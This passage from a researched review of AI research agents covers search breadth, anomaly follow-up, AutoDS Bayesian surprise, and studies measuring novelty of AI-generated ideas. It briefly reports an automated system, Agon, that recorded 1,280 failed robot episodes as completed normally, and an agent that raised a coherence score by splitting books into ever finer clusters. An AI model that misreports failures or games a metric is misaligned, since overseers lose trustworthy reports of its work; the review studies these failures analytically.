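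The filter limited what the agents could try without changing the objective. *Heuresis*, by contrast, found that novel ideas almost never matched the best known recipes. People have spent years improving the recipes for training language models, so a new idea there probably competes with much stronger methods than a new idea for reducing sycophancy does.

Novelty can also fail to improve results because the agent doesn't switch approaches when it should. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), a GPT-5 agent's solutions to machine-learning contests scored almost twice as high for novelty as those of human gold medallists but had no more impact. In one run, the agent committed to a novel approach and then got the same accuracy six times in a row. Its procedure had no mechanism for detecting that the approach had reached its limit or for returning the agent to exploration.

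The new systems ARTS, SwarmResearch and AIM all broaden the search, but they also improve how the agent reads, stores or divides up its work. Their results fit the view that a broader search helps when the agent can also recognise and develop what it finds, but they don't show that generating more varied ideas would be enough on its own.

### When to widen the search

A developer usually can't tell in advance whether good directions are rare. Zou and colleagues suggest using a greedy search to find out. Their AdaptiveSearch agent starts like autoresearch. If the score hasn't improved for a set number of experiments in a row, it permanently switches to branching out from several of the best candidates so far, working on each in turn. It averaged 0.208, ahead of both leading agents. This is only early support, because the margin is small and the agent was tested on the same 18 tasks that the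 rule was based on. But the rule takes little compute to apply and needs no knowledge of the task.

An agent that considers several kinds of solution before refining one is less likely to get stuck on a method it can't implement, as the T5 failures showed. In trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues saw agents commit to an approach too early, so they required a minimum time for exploration. Agents in the main study still settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, so time alone may not be enough.

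Once a search is under way, a flat score can have several causes, and widening the search fixes only some of them.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The best score stays flat while the agent makes ever smaller edits | The current approach is near its limit | Branch out from several stored candidates, including some that are not the best |
| New proposals reword old ones or return to the same variables | The context is full of one approach | Start an agent with an empty context and a short list of what has been tried |
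| Parallel agents all work on the current leader | They can all see the best result and copy it | Restrict each agent to the history of its own branch |
| Most runs crash or time out | The agent can't implement its ideas | Fix the code or try a simpler method |
| A different idea scores badly in one short run | The idea is weak, or the run had a bug or too little training | Read the logs before discarding it |
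| The search score rises but the score on unseen data doesn't | The search is fitting its own test | Rerun the leaders and check them on new data |

The last sign matters more in a broader search, because comparing more candidates on the same data makes it more likely that the top candidate won by chance.

When widening the search is the right response, the new attempts have to use different approaches. Virk and colleagues found that the coordinator should not tell the other agents which ideas to try, since it could get stuck on one group of ideas. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) recommends spending most experiments on the current best design and a minority on neglected directions, earlier branch points or combinations of two ideas that failed separately. It also recommends requiring the agent to try an untested mechanism at regular intervals,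 however unlikely the agent thinks it is to succeed, because the agent in the study avoided risks after failures. These proposals come from a single run, and the paper presents them as hypotheses.

How broadly to search depends on how long each experiment takes. A developer can follow a few weak branches for a while if a training run takes five minutes, but this is hardly practical if it takes days. Most of these rules also depend on detecting when a score stops rising. On a question without a verifier, the agent has no such score and has to judge from the content of its results whether to continue or change direction.

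## Noticing anomalies and following them up

When an agent's score stops rising, its current approach may be exhausted, but the flat score doesn't show what to try next. An anomaly, a result that contradicts what the researcher or the current theory predicted, can suggest a direction. At least one assumption behind the prediction must be wrong, and the agent can try to find out which one without anyone having set that question in advance. The anomaly may be unrelated to the objective or even lower the score, so an agent that judges results only by score has no reason to keep it.

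In a profile of his current team at Lila Sciences, Thomas Sheppard describes an anomaly he came across as an undergraduate intern at a company that made industrial diamonds. The company used machine learning to improve its recipes, and staff were supposed to throw out any batch that looked poor. One batch looked so strange that he kept analysing it, and he found that the company had been discarding exactly the samples it needed.

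### A question without an answer

Most research adds facts within a paradigm, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a field's shared framework. An anomaly can show that the framework is wrong, but it doesn't supply a new one. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* illustrates this with the search for the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light.

Albert Michelson and Edward Morley reasoned that the Earth's motion through the ether would create an "ether wind", so light travelling along the wind should move at a slightly different speed from light travelling across it. They sent light along two perpendicular paths and expected one beam to come back slightly later than the other, but they detected no difference.

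Physicists continued to believe in the ether, and many, including Michelson, assumed that something was hiding its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shorten in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected signal. Albert Einstein instead assumed that all observers in uniform motion measure the same speed of light, which made the ether unnecessary. At first the two theories explained the known data about equally well. Einstein's proved more valuable because it had further consequences, including the equivalence of mass and energy.

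A research agent could explain a puzzling result in a way that fits its data and still miss a new research direction. Language models are good at producing plausible explanations, but finding one that also predicts something else, and then testing that prediction, is harder.

### Following up an odd result

Following up an anomaly takes five steps. In this made-up example, a developer removes repeated passages from a language model's training data and expects the model to improve slightly.

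1. Make a prediction that can fail. "The model will get better" rules out very little. "No test score will fall by more than two points" is precise enough for a result to contradict it.
2. Look at measurements beyond the target score. The average rises by one point, so an autoresearch loop would keep the change and move on. But the separate scores show that arithmetic has fallen from 40% to 25%.
3. Rule out a mistake. The developer scores the old model again with the same program, retrains the new one from a different random start and reads some of its wrong answers. The program may simply be misreading the new model's answers.
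4. Decide whether the oddity is worth more computing power. If a small model shows the same drop, the developer can study it cheaply. If only the largest model does, each further test is expensive.
5. Find out what the result generalises to. Perhaps the model had learned arithmetic from many near-identical worked sums. If so, the filter should also damage other skills that depend on repetitive text, such as reading tables.

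If the model also gets worse at reading tables, the developer has a new question about what kinds of repetition help a model learn. The developer would not have reached that question by pursuing only the original objective, a higher average score.

#### Knowing what to expect

Without a prediction, even an obvious failure can pass as normal. *Agon* (June 2026), a paper on an automated research system, describes a trained robot policy that never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes. The system reported every episode as completed normally. It also accepted videos in which objects floated and grippers closed on empty air. The paper attributes these errors to the system's lack of an internal model of what "expected" looks like.

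*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for an agent to investigate a new material. The agent could generate many different hypotheses and test them in arbitrary order. Or it could keep several competing hypotheses, work out what each one predicts for every possible experiment, and run the most informative experiment. The second way makes anomalies much easier to notice, because the agent has recorded its predictions before it runs the experiment.

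The paper argues that current agents explore by sampling varied outputs, without improving a model of what they are studying. The language model's weights stay the same however many results it reads. The paper doesn't test this argument, and it leaves open whether a language model could do some of this learning within its context. An agent could at least write its predictions in a file and compare them with the results without changing the weights.

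#### Measuring the right things

A precise prediction doesn't help if nobody has collected the data that would contradict it. In the mid-nineteenth century, the physician William Farr mapped cholera deaths across London and found many more in low-lying districts. This fitted the theory that noxious air, which would gather in low places, caused the disease, but the real reason was that those districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. Asimov Press argues that an AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted deaths very well without finding the true cause, because he had organised his data around air quality.

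In AI research, the missing evidence is often easier to get. The agent at Amazon raised its coherence score by splitting books into ever finer clusters, and counting the books in each cluster would have revealed the problem.

#### Ruling out mistakes

One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled a surprising result well. It was asked to find a way to detect shifts in the input to a model for tabular data. After its early attempts failed, it argued that no such detector could exist and set out to write a negative-results paper. When a replication on another model seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

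But the agent had good reason to be suspicious of this surprise, because it contradicted a conclusion the agent had already reached. The agent had dropped its original hypotheses after small experiments that were too weak to rule them out. Viet Nguyen, a researcher who had worked on the same question, called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that none could work. An agent that checks only the results it doesn't expect will miss errors in the results that support its conclusions.

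False alarms like this one rarely enter the history of science, because a researcher who spends a week on an anomaly and finds a bug usually fixes it and publishes nothing. Anomalies that lead to discoveries become famous. Sheppard's account, for example, doesn't include how many other strange batches really were junk. A developer therefore can't use the successes to estimate how often following up an anomaly leads to a discovery. Developers could estimate this from the logs of research agents if someone counted every anomaly an agent pursued and recorded how much time and compute it took and whether it proved real.

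### AutoDiscovery and Bayesian surprise

*Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDS, also known as AutoDiscovery, a system designed to look for anomalies. It starts with a dataset and no research question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and earns a reward if the result reverses its language model's initial estimate of whether the hypothesis is true.

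#### Measuring surprise

To measure belief, AutoDS asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true. It does this before the experiment and again after showing the model the results. With GPT-4o, n was 30. Let k₁ be the number of "true" answers before the experiment and k₂ the number after it. AutoDS describes the model's belief θ, the probability that the data support the hypothesis, with two Beta distributions, which express uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1:

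- before the results, P(θ) = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)
- after the results, P(θ | results) = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one:

BS = D_KL( P(θ | results) ‖ P(θ) )

The calculation is easier to follow if each belief is a single probability instead of a distribution. If belief in a hypothesis rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the divergence is

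0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.989 − 0.195 ≈ 0.79 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If the belief had stayed at 0.3, the divergence would have been zero.

The full method gives different numbers for the same change. Suppose the model answers "true" 9 of 30 times before the experiment and 27 of 30 times after it. The average belief rises from 0.31 to only 0.60, because the second distribution also includes the first 30 answers. The divergence is about 5.5 nats, because the two distributions are narrow and overlap very little.

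The search uses a cruder reward. A hypothesis gets a reward of 1 if the average belief reaches or crosses 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Going from 14 "true" answers to 16 therefore gets the same reward as going from 9 to 27. AutoDS samples the answers with some randomness, so a change of two answers could easily be due to chance.

#### Searching a tree of hypotheses

AutoDS arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one grows out of an earlier one:

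1. Start at the top and move down to a hypothesis worth extending.
2. Show the model the experiments and results on that branch, and ask for a new hypothesis and a way to test it.
3. Run the test and work out the reward.
4. Add the result to the counts of every hypothesis on the way back to the top.

In step 1, AutoDS chooses between existing branches with this formula:

UCT(H) = (surprises in the branch from H) / N(H) + C √(2 ln N(parent) / N(H))

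N is the number of visits to a branch, and C sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried. With C = 1 and a parent visited 13 times, a branch that has produced 4 surprises in 10 visits scores 0.40 + 0.72 = 1.12. A branch that has produced none in 2 visits scores 0 + 1.60 = 1.60, so AutoDS tries that one next. AutoDS also uses progressive widening, which lets a hypothesis gain more direct offshoots only as its visits increase.

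Unlike the archive methods, this search needs no behaviour descriptor. The language model determines which hypotheses count as related, and the reward depends only on the change in the model's belief.

#### What it found

Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDS on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses per dataset. Using GPT-4o, AutoDS found 5–29% more surprises than the other search methods and did best on 17 datasets. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, it did no better than a greedy version of the same tree search.

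People with master's or doctoral degrees in technical subjects then rated hypotheses from four datasets. Of the surprises AutoDS found, 67% also surprised the raters. The figure was 11% when the search was instead rewarded for hypotheses the model labeled surprising, 15% for those it labeled interesting, and 21% for those it labeled useful. The model's change of belief predicted human surprise much better than its labels did, which is a warning for systems that rely on a model to judge interestingness.

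Two details weaken the comparison. The overall figure of 67% is higher than the figures for raters with low, medium and high familiarity with the data (64%, 66% and 62%), which shouldn't happen with a simple average. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between the rewards. More importantly, the survey had questions on belief, usefulness and interest, but none directly on surprise. The surprise rating appears to come from comparing a rater's belief with the result, which is close to what AutoDS was already selecting for. The raters found the hypotheses about equally interesting whichever reward the search had used.

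Surprises are also easy to produce in bulk. One program ran standard statistical tests on up to a million subsets of the data and found an average of 109 different surprises in under ten minutes, though they were shallow and each dataset needed some manual setup. Choosing which surprises deserve more work still takes research taste, and the reward doesn't help with that choice.

### Why an error can score as highly as a discovery

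Suppose the hypothesis in the earlier example is false, but the code swaps two labels and its output strongly supports the hypothesis. The model reads the output and its belief rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The divergence is still 0.79 nats, and the search still receives its reward, because neither calculation depends on whether the result is correct. AutoDS then uses the false finding to generate further hypotheses on the same branch.

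Before the system measures belief, a separate reviewer, also a language model, checks whether the code carried out the plan, and it can send a failed experiment back for revision. In a sample of 175 experiments from one dataset, two annotators judged 98% of the implementations faithful. They worked from the plan, the analysis and a summary of the review, which might not show a subtle error.

Even a 2% error rate can matter a great deal when the search selects for surprising results. At that rate, 20 of 1,000 experiments contain an error. If half of the faulty experiments overturn the model's belief and only 5% of the sound ones do, the search finds 10 false surprises and 49 real ones, so about one surprise in six is a bug. The 50% and 5% rates are invented, but errors will be overrepresented among the surprises whenever faulty experiments are more likely than sound ones to give unexpected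 results.

The human ratings don't solve this, because a wrong result that contradicts a sensible belief would also surprise people, and the raters were not checking the code.

Earlier research on artificial curiosity had a related problem. As Amayuelas and colleagues explain, an agent rewarded for prediction errors can become stuck watching random noise, because its predictions never improve. Researchers responded by rewarding learning progress, the rate at which the errors shrink, which removes the reward for noise but not necessarily for bugs. If a program swaps the same two labels every time, an agent can learn to predict its output perfectly. Only an independent check, such as a second implementation or a test on data with a known answer, would expose the mistake.

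### How agents respond to the unexpected

Researchers have begun to test whether agents use unexpected information planted in their tasks. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) put solutions where agents could find them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, in over 90% of attempts they saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but they used the command in fewer than 7%.

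An agent might leave such a command alone because using it looks like cheating, so these figures don't prove that it failed to notice the command. Engländer's explanation in this April 2026 study is that agents use the environment to fetch information they expect and rarely change their strategy because of something else they find. The tools in the scaffold, the amount of computation and the training data all affected the result. The settings that made agents most curious also gave the best scores on the ordinary versions of the tests, so curiosity didn't have to lower performance on a fixed objective.

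#### Planted false results

In June, *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested agents on something closer to research. It turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive projects in which an agent proposes a topic, designs a study, reads the result and decides what to do next. The environment sometimes replaced the real result with a plausible false one. Cui counted the agent as spotting the fake only if it immediately asked to repeat the study. The models tested included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

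When Cui showed models the fake results in isolation and asked whether they were scientifically valid, many did about as well as guessing. During a project, the share of fakes they caught could fall below that level. Cui calls this "cognitive tunneling", in which an agent busy keeping a long project coherent stops questioning what it reads.

The comparison with guessing is misleading, however, because the agents almost never asked to repeat a study with a genuine result. An agent that flagged, say, 30% of the fakes and 1% of the real results would miss most of the fakes but still tell the two apart far better than chance. These agents seem able to see a difference but need too much evidence before they object. They also had no data or code to inspect, and an agent that responded to a suspicious result with a new study instead of a repeat got no credit.

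#### Changing a belief

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) examined what agents do with evidence in general. It analyzed more than 25,000 runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to identify something hidden, such as the ions in a solution or the layout of a circuit.

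| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a claim and designed no test for it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

Some agents may have kept their first guess because it was right, and tasks with a known procedure offer few beliefs to revise, so the 71% is not the share of agents that ignored contrary evidence. The unused evidence is more worrying because it was still common (60%) on tasks where agents had to form and test hypotheses. The exact percentages also depend on how Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, labelled the steps.

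Giving agents part of a successful earlier run helped little on the harder tasks unless that part contained almost the whole solution. The model's reasoning ability explained 41.4% of the variation in success that the analysis could account for, while the choice between two general scaffolds explained only 1.5%. The small effect of scaffold choice seems to conflict with Engländer's finding that the scaffold's tools affect curiosity, but neither of these two scaffolds was built to look for anomalies, so the result doesn't show that a purpose-built one would fail.

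Physical experiments add states that the agent can't measure directly. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (September 2026), language-model agents prepared the tip of a microscope that images surfaces at the atomic scale. They could complete the task and needed human input mainly when unexpected conditions arose. They explained odd behaviour with causes they had learned during an earlier apprenticeship, such as a contaminated surface. The paper concludes that failures in unexpected conditions don't always come from a lack of scientific knowledge or poor planning.

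#### A counterintuitive result about personas

There is much less evidence about anomalies in AI research itself. The most relevant case comes from the other agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It studied the personas that language models adopt, a topic related to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful or risky answers can make it behave badly much more broadly. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this broad effect. Kirgis and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and potentially interesting.

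The run's timeline suggests that the agent made this finding, or one close to it, the centre of its paper. It had planned to show that trained traits carry over to behaviour the training didn't cover, but dropped that claim after an early test found no effect. It then reproduced its negative finding on several sizes of Qwen model and on Llama 3, a sensible check that made the result less likely to be a quirk of one model.

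The agent did not use the result to ask a wider question, such as what a model learns from harmful content but not from harmful style. In its final review, the agent objected that finding no harmful actions after training on a benign tone was "close to definitional". David Africa, one of the researchers whose question it was working on, observed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one.

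The agent could accept contrary evidence. When it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, the result overturned the paper's main claim. The agent then claimed less, but it did not find anything new to investigate. This is one run with one model, and the requirement to produce a paper within six days may have discouraged the agent from starting again.

#### Building the steps into a scaffold

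A developer can make some of these steps mandatory. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes an automated laboratory for battery materials that has a dedicated agent for them. One call to a language model searches the data for abnormal samples, and another proposes a cause, which researchers can test with follow-up experiments. A sample counts as abnormal if its X-ray pattern shows an unexpected crystal phase, or if it conducts ions much better or worse than chemically similar samples.

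The comparison with similar samples provides the expectation that the system in *Agon* lacked. An AI research agent could likewise compare each training run with the most similar runs on a range of measurements, instead of only checking whether the loss fell. People would still have chosen the measurements, so the agent would miss an anomaly in anything they hadn't thought to record.

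## Measuring how new AI-generated research ideas are

Someone has to check whether an agent's research ideas are new, however it produced them. A reviewer can often tell whether one proposal repeats a paper they know. It is harder to tell whether an agent's thousand proposals range across a field or cluster in a small part of it, and rating them one by one won't show which.

### How to measure novelty

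Anyone who measures novelty has to make four choices.

1. The unit. Rating a single idea can show that it repeats a paper. Only a measurement of a whole set can show that the agent keeps proposing the same sort of thing.
2. The comparison. Prior papers show whether an idea is already in the literature. Ideas that people had from the same starting point show whether the agent explores as widely as they do.
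3. The judge. Experts are slow and often disagree about novelty. Embeddings are cheap but can confuse new wording with new substance. Language models can read an idea, but someone has to check their ratings against those of experts. Later impact is harder to argue with, but it takes years and gives no credit to ideas that nobody pursued.
4. The controls. People and agents should start from the same papers and supply the same number of ideas in the same format, and the judges shouldn't know who wrote which. The agent must not have access to papers published after the starting point. It also helps to know how similar two clearly different ideas on the same topic normally look to the chosen measure.

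A common measure for a set is its breadth, the average distance between every pair of ideas. An embedding model turns each idea into a vector, and the cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way and grows as they diverge. For n ideas with vectors eᵢ, each scaled to length 1:

Breadth = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − eᵢ·eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Suppose an agent proposes ideas A, B and C. A and B are 0.2 apart, A and C are 0.3 apart, and B and C are 0.7 apart. The breadth is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 = 0.4.

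Another agent proposes three ideas that are all 0.1 apart, so its breadth is 0.1. If each of the six ideas is 0.5 away from the nearest published paper, a reviewer who sees them one at a time could find the two agents equally original, even though the second agent's three ideas are more or less the same.

Breadth doesn't measure how many different ideas a set contains, though. A set with ten copies of one idea and ten copies of another, at a distance of 0.8 from the first, has a breadth of 0.42, slightly more than the set of A, B and C. Careful researchers therefore also look at what the ideas are.

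### 219,655 ideas, each from five papers

Tang and Yang's *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (May 2026) is the largest measurement of this kind discussed here. Each run gave an agent the titles and abstracts of five related "seed" papers and asked for a new idea. The seeds came from 155 research areas in 12 fields. The study tested five frameworks, ranging from a single prompt (zero-shot) to Co-Scientist, in which several agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses in a tournament. All the prompts asked for novelty, and one demanded an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". All the frameworks except zero-shot could search for more papers, but only among those available when the seeds appeared.

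A language model then reduced every idea and every human paper to a research question and a method, which removed some differences in format. The study compared 219,655 valid ideas with human work in four ways.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Human papers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 | Seed papers |
| Distance from the average of the five seeds | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers citing at least one seed |
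| Share of the next year's most frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers citing at least one seed |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 | Later papers citing at least one seed |

The ideas generated from one set of seed papers had low breadth. The papers were about how neural networks can relate distant points in a graph, and two of them used random walks and polynomial attention. With the same language model, the five frameworks proposed PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN. Any of these might pass as new on its own, but they all build on random walks, polynomial methods or both.

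The results for distance are less convincing than those for breadth. A later paper may cite a seed only for a dataset or a technique and be about something else, which makes the human papers look farther from the seeds. The agents were told to ground their ideas in the five papers, which partly explains why they stayed close to them. The agents also started from only five abstracts, while researchers draw on years of reading and failed experiments.

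Distance also depends heavily on the scaffold. Zero-shot ideas were 0.265 from the seeds. Ideas from Agent Laboratory, a framework in which a simulated postdoc and PhD student discuss a plan, were 0.382 away, nearly as far as human papers. But Agent Laboratory had the lowest breadth of the five. Its agents are prompted to specify which machine-learning models and datasets to use, whatever the field. That may have moved chemistry ideas, for example, further from their seeds while making them more similar to each other.

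The keyword measure covers the 10% of keywords that people in the field used most often in the following year, so it favours ideas on topics that are about to become popular. Zero-shot had the highest coverage of any framework (33.1%) even though its ideas stayed closest to the seeds. The citation score is an even weaker measure. For an AI idea, it is the average score of the 20 most similar human papers, and when Tang and Yang tested this proxy on human papers, its correlation with their actual citations was only 0.155. The overall figure of 0.387 is lower than the score of every individual framework (0.411 to 0.427), which shouldn't happen with a simple average.

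Four of the five language models were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, accounted for about 1% of the runs, all with seeds from 2022. It did no better on breadth, scoring 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, and its ideas were closer to the seeds than those of any other model, but its citation score matched the human one. This is some evidence that a stronger model doesn't automatically explore more widely, but it comes from one model and a small sample.

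Mathematics was the only field where AI ideas were not narrower than human papers. Their breadth was 0.008 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. In computer science, the breadth of human papers was 0.032 higher. However, the computer science areas sampled included error-correcting codes and radio networks, so the result is weak evidence about research on language models.

The breadth result is the most reliable of the four, though the difference is modest. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers. This result applies to agents that propose ideas from a short reading list without running experiments.

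### A preference for combining

Classifying ideas can show in what way a set is narrow, while measuring breadth shows only that it is narrow. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 papers from *Nature Communications* and three leading machine-learning conferences and identified four to eight earlier papers that each one built on. They gave the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers to nine models to generate ideas. Another model sorted the human and AI ideas into seven categories by the gap they addressed and seven by their main method.

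Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to bridge separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Synthesis was the main method in 22.5% to 39% of the models' ideas, compared with 5% of the human ideas. People were more likely to propose replacing one faulty component. Such proposals made up 9% of human ideas but under 1% of those from the two models examined in detail.

The human ideas had an advantage because they came from published papers and had survived experiments and peer review, while the models' ideas were first drafts. The prompt also told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages bridging, but Chen and colleagues report that other wordings produced the same preference. When two of the models worked from summaries of the full papers, their ideas moved slightly further from the human pattern.

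These figures are compatible with Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that 72% of experts' solutions were recombinations. Jaffe and Sherburn looked at where a solution's parts came from, while Chen and colleagues looked at a paper's main purpose. A paper that replaces one component with another known one could count as recombination under the first scheme without counting as synthesis under the second.

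### What 6,749 scientists found

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge AI-generated ideas about their own work. For each of 121,640 recent preprints, a language model extracted the puzzle it addressed and the background, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed their own hypotheses. In the June 2026 study, 6,749 authors each rated up to five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would adopt them.

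The authors are well placed to judge AI ideas, but the more an idea resembled their own, the less novel they found it and the more willing they were to adopt it. In deciding what to adopt, they gave an idea's probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. Surveys of which ideas experts would pursue will therefore tend to favour familiar ones.

A separate analysis of the hypotheses found that ordinary chat models gave similar answers to the same puzzle, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave a wider range. The study could not reliably establish whether reasoning models' answers vary as much as people's.

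Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect when they switched reasoning on. The share of bridging ideas rose from 50% to 71% with Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their comparison is better controlled because they tested each model with and without reasoning, but it covers only two models. The two results may be compatible, since reasoning could lead a model to more varied subjects while it makes the same kind of proposal about each.

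Every model that Bao and colleagues tested was less likely than the scientists to propose a null hypothesis, which predicts no effect or no relationship. In AI research, a null hypothesis might be that a popular way of filtering training data makes no difference. Such a hypothesis can be valuable if everyone expects an effect. Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely propose null hypotheses because journals publish few null results, so the models have seen few in training.

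The scientists rated only AI-generated ideas, so we can't tell from their scores whether they would have found people's ideas more novel. The preprints were from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so the results are indirect evidence about AI research.

### From a promising proposal to a finished project

An earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) by Chenglei Si and colleagues, had seemed to show that models were more original than experts. Researchers in natural language processing rated human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The AI ideas scored 0.63 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale, and 0.88 points higher when a person had chosen the best AI ideas. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

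The reviewers saw a heavily filtered selection and judged the ideas one at a time, so they could not have seen how often the system repeated itself. The system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 4,000 ideas per topic, and removing near-duplicates left about 200. When another team later ran it with 500 ideas per topic, 138 remained. Generating eight times as many ideas produced less than one and a half times as many distinct ones.

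Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested how well the ideas worked in practice. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea or an AI one. Each spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 and 4.90 | 5.78 and 4.73 |
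| Excitement | 4.40 and 4.48 | 5.65 and 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 and 4.78 | 6.00 and 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 and 3.97 | 5.38 and 3.41 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. Human ideas ended up ahead on each, but with only 43 projects, none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment therefore removed the evidence that AI ideas were better, but it did not prove that they were worse. It also casts doubt on expert ratings of untested proposals, since scores before and after execution mostly correlated only weakly.

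Some of the apparent novelty may have been unrecognised borrowing. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume each document was plagiarised and look for its source. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from a cheaper version of Si's system, four of the original study's showcase proposals and ten papers by The AI Scientist. The experts found that 24% copied a method from one or two papers or took much of it from two or three, and the source papers' authors confirmed these cases. The figure was 36% when cases where the authors couldn't be reached were included. The plagiarism check in Si's system had rejected only about 1% of proposals.

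The experts did not examine any human proposals in this way, so there is no normal rate of borrowing for comparison. Although they were suspicious readers, they rated two documents "Original" and 14 as having only "Minor Similarity" to earlier work. *Heuresis* uses the same names for its top ratings, but almost none of its ideas received them. Its judge was different and may have been stricter, but the ideas were also different.

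Models have improved since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Chen and colleagues' study, ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than human ones for identifying a precise bottleneck (2.60 against 2.56 out of 3) and contained less boilerplate. So individual proposals have become more specific, but the set as a whole still leaned heavily towards bridging. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of developments up to June 2026, still conclude that AI-generated ideas often get worse once someone implements them. Repeating the execution experiment with current models would be the most direct way to check whether that is true of them.

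### Can a language model judge novelty?

Most developers can't afford about a hundred hours of expert work per idea, so many ask a language model to rate ideas instead. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared such ratings with what researchers later published. A model proposed 200 ideas on ten AI topics as if it were June 2023. Half came from a system that searched the literature first, and half from a prompt with only the topic. Jiang then looked for similar papers among 27,589 published over the next 30 months. Each idea received the score of its best match, based 60% on citations and 40% on whether the paper appeared at a top conference. Ideas without a match scored zero.

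The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same overall rating (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). But the literature-based ideas scored 2.5 times as high on average, and 81% of them matched a later paper, compared with 42% of the others. Among the literature-based ideas, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). In the other group the correlation was −0.14, which could be due to chance.

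That negative correlation doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, because even a perfect judge of novelty might show one. An idea scores only if it resembles a published paper, so a truly unusual idea usually gets zero. Jiang acknowledges this bias. The model may also have been trained on some of the papers it was meant to anticipate, since its training data ran to December 2023, six months past the supposed starting date. But both groups of ideas came from the same model, so this overlap doesn't explain the difference between them.

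The examples reveal more about the judge's mistakes. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a broad game-theoretic framework for aligning multi-agent systems, although the idea matched no published work, and a lower score of 7.33 to a specific proposal for making image generators more efficient, which anticipated a published method.

Bao and colleagues compared models' ratings with scientists' ratings, which avoids rewarding conformity. None of the three models they used as judges had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any quality. The models tended to rate everything as fairly good. When asked to pick the more novel of two ideas, o4-mini Deep Research, which could search the web, agreed with the scientist 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Measures based on word overlap and embedding distance were also close to chance.

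Training a judge on the scientists' ratings worked better. After this training, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, picked the idea the scientist found more novel 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. For comparison, two human reviewers of the same conference submissions agree on which is better about 61% of the time, although that is a different task. Such a judge learns only what scientists currently find novel, so in a long search it would have the same drawback as any other unchanging judge.

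Models are more reliable when asked narrower questions. In Chen and colleagues' study, the model's labels for the type of gap agreed closely with those of two human readers (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A developer will probably learn more by asking a model which earlier paper uses the same method, and then reading that paper, than by asking for a novelty score out of ten.

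### Why models give similar answers

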